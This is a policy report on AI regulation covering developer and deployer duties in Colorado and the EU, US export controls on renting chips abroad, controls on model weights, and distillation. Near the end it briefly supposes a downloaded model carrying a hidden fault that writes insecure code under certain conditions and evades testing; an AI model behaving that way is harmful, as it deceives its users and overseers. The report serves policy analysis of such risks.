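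A duty to compensate can instead go to whoever is able to pay, since an injured child's family gains little from a judgment against a company with no money. But a rich company that cannot prevent the harm can only insure against it, and if it pays, the companies that could prevent the harm may become less careful. The family also gains little if a company's money is beyond a German court's reach, as the Chinese developer's may be.

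The best division probably uses all three ideas for different duties. The French company would build the safety check, the developer would disclose what it knows and investigate faults that several customers report, and insurance would help compensate patients when the French company could not do so alone. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend regulating the whole chain of risk around a particular use. They think rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow because a model's uses have so little in common. Their argument is persuasive for doses and job applications, but less so for a fault that one developer could remove for all its customers at once.

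### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado has written this division into law twice. *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas like employment, lending and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by these systems. The developer had to give the deployer enough information to assess the system's effects, and the deployer had to repeat that assessment every year.

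That law never took effect. Technology companies had warned that it would drive business out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026), and consumer groups and industry negotiated over changes. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive", CBS News (2026) reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces it from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays the change.

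| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developer and deployer must both take reasonable care | No such duty |
| Developer's information for the deployer | Training data, limits, tests, and steps taken against bias | Intended uses, training data "to the extent known", known limits, instructions, notice of important updates |
| Deployer's own checks | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | Neither required; must keep records for three years |
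| After a decision against someone | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| A modification counts if it | Creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Materially changes the system's use |

The 2024 law required developers and deployers to guard against harm, while its replacement mainly requires them to explain what they are doing. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026), as introduced, included rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. But a developer that tests for bias now has more to disclose than one that does not, and the new law drops the general duty of care that balanced this.

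In one respect, the new law gives people more information about the supply chain. Someone refused a loan or a treatment can ask for the system's name and version and its developer's name, as far as the developer has given the deployer this information. Article 26 would not give the German patient these details. Under the new law, a developer that withholds information the deployer needs must at least say that it is doing so.

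Colorado's experience provides little evidence about which division of duties protects people better, because the stricter version of its law never took effect. It does show that companies will resist a duty of care more strongly than a duty to disclose, and that legislators may yield to that resistance before they see how the law works in practice.

### What contracts can shift

Companies also divide duties among themselves. When the Chinese developer supplies a model for a high-risk system, Article 25 will require it and the French company to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the French company will get. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The agreement matters a great deal to the French company because it bought a model and built the system itself, so it cannot rely on the help that Article 25 guarantees to someone who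 takes over an existing system.

A contract can change who counts as the provider in only one of Article 25's three situations. If a hospital group sold the French company's system under its own name, the two could agree that the French company would keep the provider's duties. The article does not allow this when a hospital substantially modifies the system, so the hospital would have the provider's duties whatever its contract said.

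The companies can still decide who finally pays. The French company might ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses. Suppose the developer agrees but caps the indemnity at a year's licence fees of €200,000. If the French company then had to pay a €600,000 fine and €5 million to injured patients, it would recover less than 4 per cent of its losses. A court might also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a fine, and the French company might have to sue in China to recover anything.

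An indemnity does not bind the patient or the regulator, who never agreed to it. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The regulator can fine the French company even if the developer has promised to reimburse the company.

Contracts tend to favour the stronger party. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, urged EU legislators to stop larger companies from using contracts to push compliance duties onto smaller providers. Article 25 contains no general ban on this. A small French company that needs a particular model may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

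Terms of use can shift more responsibility than an indemnity does, because the law often considers what a supplier intended. If a company selling a general-purpose assistant in Europe clearly forbids customers to turn it into a high-risk system, it does not have to help those who do. Colorado's new law similarly exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms prohibit using its output for them. These exemptions are fair to a supplier whose customers ignore its instructions, but they are much harder to justify if the supplier knows that hospitals are using its product to choose doses and continues to charge them for it.

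## Regulating through data centres and cloud providers

The AI Act and the American state laws impose duties on organisations that build or use AI. The Singaporean company that rents out the 2,000 H100s has none of these duties, although it could end the training run in minutes by cutting off the developer's access. It also has a building and expensive machines, and it needs to buy more of them, so a regulator can reach it more easily than it can reach a developer in Shanghai. Since November 2026 the United States has used such companies to limit who can train large models abroad.

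### Four tasks for a compute provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure the systems in their data centres, which may hold the weights of unreleased models, and record how much computing power each customer uses. They would also verify what customers claim about their work and enforce rules by refusing or cutting off customers who break them.

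Record keeping adds little work for a provider that already bills by the hour. Verification is more intrusive, and enforcement lets one private company stop another's business, perhaps by mistake. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a wrongful interruption would usually delay the run rather than ruin it, provided they could still retrieve their files. Even so, a provider should probably need a regulator's order to cut off a customer during a training run, except in an emergency.

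Heim and colleagues argued that a provider can learn how much computation a customer used, and whether the customer was training a model or running one, without reading the customer's code or data. Suppose the Singaporean operator knows only that the developer had 2,000 H100s for 90 days. At top speed the chips would have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the operator cannot tell whether the run passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It could tell from a record of how hard the chips worked. If they averaged 40 per cent of top speed, the total was 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP; to reach the threshold, they would have needed to average 65 per cent. The European Commission could use such a record to check the developer's own figure, if the operator volunteered it or if Malaysia or Singapore obtained it.

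Training and inference also tend to look different from outside. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. A service for the public usually runs on smaller groups of chips and is busier by day than by night. The distinction is becoming less clear because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, so training itself includes inference.

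Electricity use and network traffic do not reveal what a model is for, because training on medical records and training on malicious software can produce the same pattern. A customer can also rent computing power through another company. A provider that earns millions from a customer has little reason to question it closely unless the law requires it to.

### The rental route

American export controls originally applied to buying advanced chips but not to renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls in October of that year, requiring suppliers to get a licence to send such chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not mention renting, and Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that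 BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia could therefore apparently still rent them from someone who had bought them.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and suggests that people also smuggled some of the chips into China. The timing makes regulatory arbitrage a more convincing explanation, though import figures cannot separate Chinese demand from other demand.

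The Biden administration tried to deal with both routes in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. A single customer outside the most restricted countries could receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Large operators from allied countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres in much of the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

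BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and companies were unsure how much of the earlier law remained. In guidance a year later, BIS confirmed that suppliers still needed a licence to send chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, because that requirement predated the rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, according to Mondaq.

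BIS's January 2026 policy on licensing certain chips for export to China itself (Federal Register, 2026) required the recipient to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule made such customer checks a condition of supplying data centres around the world.

### What triggers the new licence

BIS published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. The rule covers the same sort of chips as earlier rules, but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because a presidential order changed the government's vocabulary.

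The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides each application individually.

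TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). National Law Review uses the slightly more exact figure of 15,832 and calculates how many units of various kinds exceed the limit.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
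|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Chinese developer's 2,000 H100s total 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy in a year without a licence.

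Because TPP measures speed, a developer can partly make up for having fewer chips by using them for longer. With 757 H100s, just under the limit, the hypothetical 90-day run would take 238 days. The same chips could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in a little over a year. In a fast-moving industry, a delay of several months might make a model much less useful to a military or a company, but the rule would not have prevented its training.

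The rule applies only to data centres abroad. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so this rule alone would not stop the Chinese developer from renting 2,000 H100s in Virginia. The distinction makes some sense because American officials could inspect those servers, or order the operator to disconnect the customer, without Malaysia's consent.

### Adding up linked data centres

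The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a customer's chips in one data centre or across several "linked" ones, whose networks let them share work and operate as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between two connected buildings. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each would exceed the limit, with 15.8 million TPP.

How to count several customers is less clear. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre. Each has 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the two amounts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) treats the question as unresolved. Adding them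 makes sense if BIS wants to limit China's total access to computing power, but the operator might then have to refuse a small customer because of what a larger one had rented.

A developer can still rent from operators that have no connection with one another. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three operators, it would have 2,100 chips without taking any operator over the limit, and no operator would see the total. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because connecting the sites well enough might also make them count as linked. But it could run hundreds of smaller experiments or serve a finished model to users.

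### Customer checks and presumed knowledge

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows, and American export law counts being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. Without further rules, a supplier could protect itself by not asking who rents the chips. BIS therefore expects the supplier to obtain evidence of the data centre's "know your customer" checks. The checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in a restricted country.

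If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this warning sign before the sale. Until then, the law presumes the supplier knows that the data centre is serving restricted companies above the limit. This would give a distributor selling servers to the Singaporean company a strong reason to ask about its customers, and the company a strong reason to answer.

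The checks can extend to a customer's own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that, according to the rule's preamble, a data centre may be serving a restricted company even when its direct customer is unrestricted. This happens if the customer trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or provides models to one. Suppose a Thai company rented 1,000 H100s, trained a translation model and sold it to an online shop in Shanghai. The data centre might need a licence even though nobody in China had used its chips.

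Covering companies that train models on a Chinese company's behalf closes an obvious loophole. The part about providing models is much harder to apply. Read literally, it could include a Thai company that published its weights for anyone to download, since Chinese companies could download them too. The operator could hardly discover this from its own records, so it would have to rely on promises in its customers' contracts.

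### When a change of customer counts as a transfer

A data centre might import its chips lawfully and find a Chinese customer later. BIS treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires a licence even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. Suppose the Singaporean company already rents 700 H100s (11.1 million TPP) to the developer, and the developer asks for 100 more. That would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP, so the company would need a licence before agreeing.

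The duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. So that operators know this, a supplier that sends chips without a licence must tell the buyer that later changes may require one, according to National Law Review. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific shipment or customer.

Operators already serving restricted companies on a significant scale are not exempt. They must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face "future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not explain what happens if an operator applies in time but receives no answer. If the grace period lets existing customers carry on as before, a 90-day training run that started the day before publication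 could finish before the deadline.

### The exception for recommender systems

The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for this purpose if the supplier filed a report with BIS, but it could not use them to write advertisements, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content.

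The exception is narrowly worded but hard to enforce. The same chips can rank products one day and train a language model the next. The total amount of computation would not reveal the change, and a customer might disguise other signs of it. An operator that applied the word "only" strictly would have to examine its customer's work more closely than it does for billing. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to do this kind of verification in a targeted way that respects privacy.

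### Licences for six countries

Section 744.24 applies worldwide. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. These are the countries where BIS sees an unusual risk that someone will divert chips to prohibited users. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country's government cooperates with the agency on enforcement.

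Companies with American headquarters are exempt only if their suppliers file monthly reports listing the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. The exemption does not cover § 744.24, so an American operator in Malaysia would need the same licence as the Singaporean operator to rent 2,000 H100s to the Chinese developer.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) counts the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country, with better terms than the other five. BIS reviews applications for the Emirates with a presumption of approval, and it requires no destination licence if the recipient and all users are on a list of approved organisations. These terms result from changes BIS made in July 2026, and they do not exempt the Emirates' data centres from § 744.24 either.

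### Whether BIS has the power to regulate renting

The legal objection to the rule is that Congress gave BIS authority over goods, software and technology, while renting out computing power is a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS once advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (its export regulations), reasoning that the customer received no goods, software or technology.

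BIS can answer that it is still regulating chips. Its regulations already treated a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and export authorities routinely forbid buyers to use ordinary goods for certain purposes, such as building missiles. On this view, training a large model for a Chinese company is another forbidden use.

The argument is strongest when a supplier sends new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies. It is weaker for chips that an operator bought years ago without any such condition. Those chips do the same calculations in the same place, but for a different customer. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

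The history of the Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version, Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports, but the bill has not become law. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority.

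BIS's support for the bill does not settle whether it already had the power, since an agency may ask for clearer powers without conceding that it has none. But that support makes it harder for BIS to argue that the law was clear all along. WilmerHale also sees a sign that departments disagreed about issuing the rule, because BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

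### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS also asserts in the preamble that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to that entity. BIS reads the control as also covering chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

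This test is separate from the 12 million TPP limit and can give a different result, because it depends on a customer's share of the data centre. The examples apply only if the Chinese customer did not buy the chips.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Share | TPP provided | Above the 2026 limit? | Within BIS's reading of the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | Yes | No |
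| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 31.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 9.5 million | No | No |

The Singaporean company might therefore have been part of a violation since 2023 or done nothing wrong, depending on how many other chips it had in the building and what its supplier knew at the time of the sale. If a data centre opened with customers from several countries and had mostly Chinese customers a year later, it would be hard to say that its chips were exported "for" a Chinese company.

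Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review describes them as retroactive. BIS's reading of the words "for an entity" is possible. But a company that read those words alongside the agency's 2009 and 2014 advice had good reason to think that renting was legal, and as late as May 2026 BIS was allowing genuine operators to keep using their chips. Penalties for past rentals are therefore much harder to justify than limits on future ones.

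Operators must decide whether to report themselves before anyone settles the legal question. Reporting means admitting to conduct that a court might later find lawful, while staying silent risks harsher treatment if BIS turns out to be right, and perhaps the loss of the next shipment in the meantime.

### How the host countries have responded

Malaysia began tightening its own controls before the American rule. Its trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The permit requirement deals with smuggling but not with renting, because rented chips stay in Malaysia.

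Malaysia's newer plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use would help officials check what operators report. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling might draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 2,000 chips should need about 2.8 megawatts when running at full load. If a company declared 2,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 500, officials would have reason to ask whether the rest were idle or somewhere else. The figures would not show whether the people using the chips were in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur.

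Singapore has relied on its own criminal law. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Ministers said the servers might have contained NVIDIA chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore could bring such a case without enforcing American export law, because lying to a supplier is an offence there regardless of what the United States prohibits. The same approach would not work against an operator that rents to a Chinese customer without deceiving anyone.

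The governments hosting these data centres have reasons both to help the United States and to hold back. Better enforcement could make it easier for their companies to obtain chips, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The Emirates' treatment shows that a government can win better terms. But Malaysia would bear much of the cost if Chinese customers left. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore has promised to treat renting computing power to a Chinese company as an offence in itself.

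### Megaspeed and the test of enforcement

The American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that operates NVIDIA chips in South-East Asia, is an early sign of how hard the rule will be to enforce. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had grown out of a Chinese gaming company and bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA's products. American officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls, and Singapore's police were also investigating it. NVIDIA said it had found no reason to believe that anyone was diverting the chips.

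By November 2026 the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive that month but returned on 23 November, according to NPR. On 3 December Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips, PBS News reported. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

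Finding the chips in a Malaysian data centre would be evidence against smuggling, but to investigate renting, investigators would need to know who controls Megaspeed and who uses its computing power. Singapore can demand the company's ownership records, Malaysia can inspect the machines, and Megaspeed has the customer accounts. BIS can require all of this information as a condition of future supplies, but if Megaspeed does not need more American chips, BIS will need help from the two governments to get it.

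## Controlling model weights that can be copied

Investigators can look for Megaspeed's chips in a building, but the file of weights a developer gets from training a model on such chips is harder to find. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the file is 140 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can carry it from Malaysia to France in about 19 minutes. The 90-day training run that produced it would have cost about $8.6 million in chip rental, at $2 an hour for each chip.

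A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays in place. If customs officers seize a smuggled chip, the smuggler has one chip fewer, but deleting a copied file achieves little if another copy exists.

Running a model still requires hardware, though far less than training it. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the 140-gigabyte file. A form of compression called quantisation can store each weight in half a byte, which shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes so that it fits on one chip, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

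### Kept, hosted, stolen and published

A government's useful options depend on who has a copy of the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers usually sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. One company can then correct the model or switch it off, and regulators know whom to contact.

When weights are hosted abroad, another company holds them and another state has jurisdiction over them. When the imaginary training run ends, the weights are on the Singaporean company's machines in Malaysia, where a local court could order the operator to hand over the disks. A government can set conditions before weights go abroad, such as requiring the developer to encrypt them and the operator to delete them when the contract ends.

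A thief ignores such conditions, so the law has to prevent theft mainly by making developers protect their weights. After a theft, prosecutors can charge the thief and any company that knowingly uses the copy, if they can find the suspects and the country where the suspects are based cooperates.

Once a developer publishes weights, an unknown number of people hold lawful copies, and most of them have never dealt with the developer. An export licence requirement can restrain a company that wants to host its model abroad, but it can't stop the spread of weights that anyone can already download.

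### The American control on closed weights

The United States adopted the first export control on model weights in January 2025 (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*). It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule added an entry to the export-control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS left out models below that threshold because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers could supply similar ones.

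Companies needed a licence to send the covered weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse unless the recipient was in the United States or one of 18 allies. Companies headquartered in those countries could receive weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility that met American security standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that a terrorist group that obtained the weights through a single leak might have the model's abilities permanently, and could more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons.

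The control also applied to the weights of any model above the threshold that was trained abroad on American chips, even if neither the developer nor the data centre was American. The hypothetical 90-day run used about a sixteenth of the threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered it. If the run had been large enough, the Chinese developer would have needed an American licence to send its own model from Malaysia to Shanghai, and BIS would almost certainly have refused.

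The rule did not restrict API access, and it exempted published weights. Published weights that a developer trained further also stayed exempt if the added training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The French company's 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning would have been well within this limit.

Another exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best model with published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free. The reasoning was sensible, but the exemption meant that a foreign laboratory, for example one in Hangzhou, could loosen American export controls by publishing the weights of a model better than any already published.

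In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government set aside the control along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department announced the decision by press release, and the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule, Pillsbury reports. The November 2026 rule on remote access finally removed 4E091 and its extension to foreign-trained weights, according to Holland & Knight.

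The control on weights was in the regulations for 22 months but was never tested, so nobody knows from experience whether it would have prevented a leak. Its removal does not mean the United States has given up controlling models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen. A July issue of the bulletin reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. Orders against named models need no compute threshold, but developers and their customers get much less warning.

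### China's draft controls

China moved towards controlling weights as the United States was moving away from it. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national catalogue of export controls. The proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

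A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or was among the world's leading models. Core technology includes weights, source code and methods for making training more efficient. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Four models released since mid-2024 had passed two trillion parameters.

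The parameter test catches more Chinese models because many of them use only a small part of their network for each token. Training a model that has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion at a time on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion), a sixth of the compute threshold. However, developers could avoid the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

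The test for leading models is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, a model must rank in the global top ten in a mainstream ranking of overall performance, specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A modest model could therefore qualify by ranking ninth in medical skill. The draft does not specify a ranking body.

Training data can also bring a model under the controls. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model could be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and it met several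 safety conditions.

Existing Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or cooperation. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a guide for Chinese technology companies, warned in 2025 that it was unclear when API access counted as an export. The commerce ministry has now said that, under the proposed controls, this depends on how a foreign customer gets the model. The table shows how this applies to a model that meets one of the tests.

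| How the developer supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API | Not controlled |
| By licensing the weights to the French company | Export that needs a licence |
| By running it on its own servers abroad | Export, but it could get an automatic licence |
| By running it on the Singaporean company's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| By publishing the weights | Automatic licence for open-source work; no control once the weights are public |

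An automatic licence lets an export go ahead once the company has registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers the act of publishing weights, which are private until then. ChinaTalk points out that the new registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases. In its view, the draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

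Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of its owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence, and that the bans and licensing requirements are still proposals. Public comments closed on 15 November, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

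The imaginary developer's model, with 70 billion parameters and 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls far short of the compute and parameter thresholds. Unless it ranks in a top ten, the main question is what data it was trained on. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens and regulators measured the share by tokens, the 0.1 per cent allowance would be 15 billion tokens. A large collection of Chinese hospital records might exceed that, and regulators might well consider the records important data.

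Even then, the developer could argue that it exported nothing from China, because the weights were created in Malaysia. That argument is probably weak, because the developer owns the weights and is in China, and the registration rules cover licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Its engineers may also have sent source code from Shanghai to Malaysia to start the run. If 4E091 had survived and the model had been large enough, the developer might have needed US permission to send the weights to China and Chinese permission to send them to Paris.

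### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union has no comparable licence for exporting weights. It regulates a model when the model reaches the European market, which can happen through a download. Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act exempt the provider of an open-source model from the documentation duties and, if the provider is foreign, from the duty to appoint a representative in the Union.

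To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models that people must pay for and licences that forbid commercial use. An open-source provider still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data.

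The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If the Chinese developer published its model after the 90-day run, it could use the exemption. After a 180-day run, it would have to meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, whether or not it gave the weights away.

Lawmakers justified the lighter duties partly by the transparency that openness provides. That argument is good for testing, since anyone can run a published model and see what it does, but weaker for training data. Nobody can tell from 70 billion weights which medical records the developer used, so the regulators investigating wrong doses for children would still lack the document most likely to help them, even with the whole model.

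The limit for systemic-risk models makes sense because a provider cannot recall published weights once other people have copied them, even if the Commission demands a withdrawal or recall under Article 93.

### Copying a model through its answers

Neither 4E091 nor the Chinese draft restricts API access, which leaves room for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The developer never obtains the weights, but it may get some of the same abilities cheaply. For example, ten million answers averaging 1,000 tokens would cost $100,000 at $10 per million tokens.

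On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but only by contract. An American company seeking damages might have to sue in China, against a customer that had opened its accounts under other names.

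Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice during talks in July, according to Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These anonymous opinions can't settle how much distillation matters, but the second view is more plausible because a developer still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn another model's answers into a good model.

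American companies can limit distillation by checking who their customers are, restricting the number of requests and closing suspicious accounts. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers, and a patient rival can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. None of these measures is possible with published weights, because anyone can generate as many answers as they like on their own machines.

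### Who can still act after publication

The website that hosts the file is the easiest organisation to reach. It can remove a model within minutes, which stops most casual users from finding it. It can also block exact copies by comparing their fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people can share the file through a site in another country or directly with each other. Removal works best in the first hours, when few people have a copy, but regulators also know least about the model then.

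Compute providers have some power over the largest models. Even at half a byte each, the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte and need at least 13 H100s, which most people would have to rent. A government could order providers in its territory not to run a particular model, although they would need some way of recognising it on a customer's machines. The November 2026 limit on Chinese companies' remote access would not prevent such rentals, since 13 H100s are less than 2 per cent of it. The imaginary model, by contrast, can run on an office computer without a compute provider.

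Authority over deployers is much stronger. German regulators can order the hospital to stop using the system regardless of where the weights came from or how many other copies exist. The same applies to banks, employers and other organisations that regulators can locate and penalise. But governments usually fear other users more, such as criminals who download a model to write malicious software without registering as deployers.

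As customers, governments can also decide which models to buy without needing jurisdiction over the developers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported. Their report found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

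A downloaded Chinese model could contain a hidden fault that makes it write insecure code in certain circumstances, and testing might miss it. But if an American company runs the model on its own servers, using it does not in itself send data to China, and the model keeps working if its developer withdraws support. In both respects it is safer than a Chinese service reached through an API.

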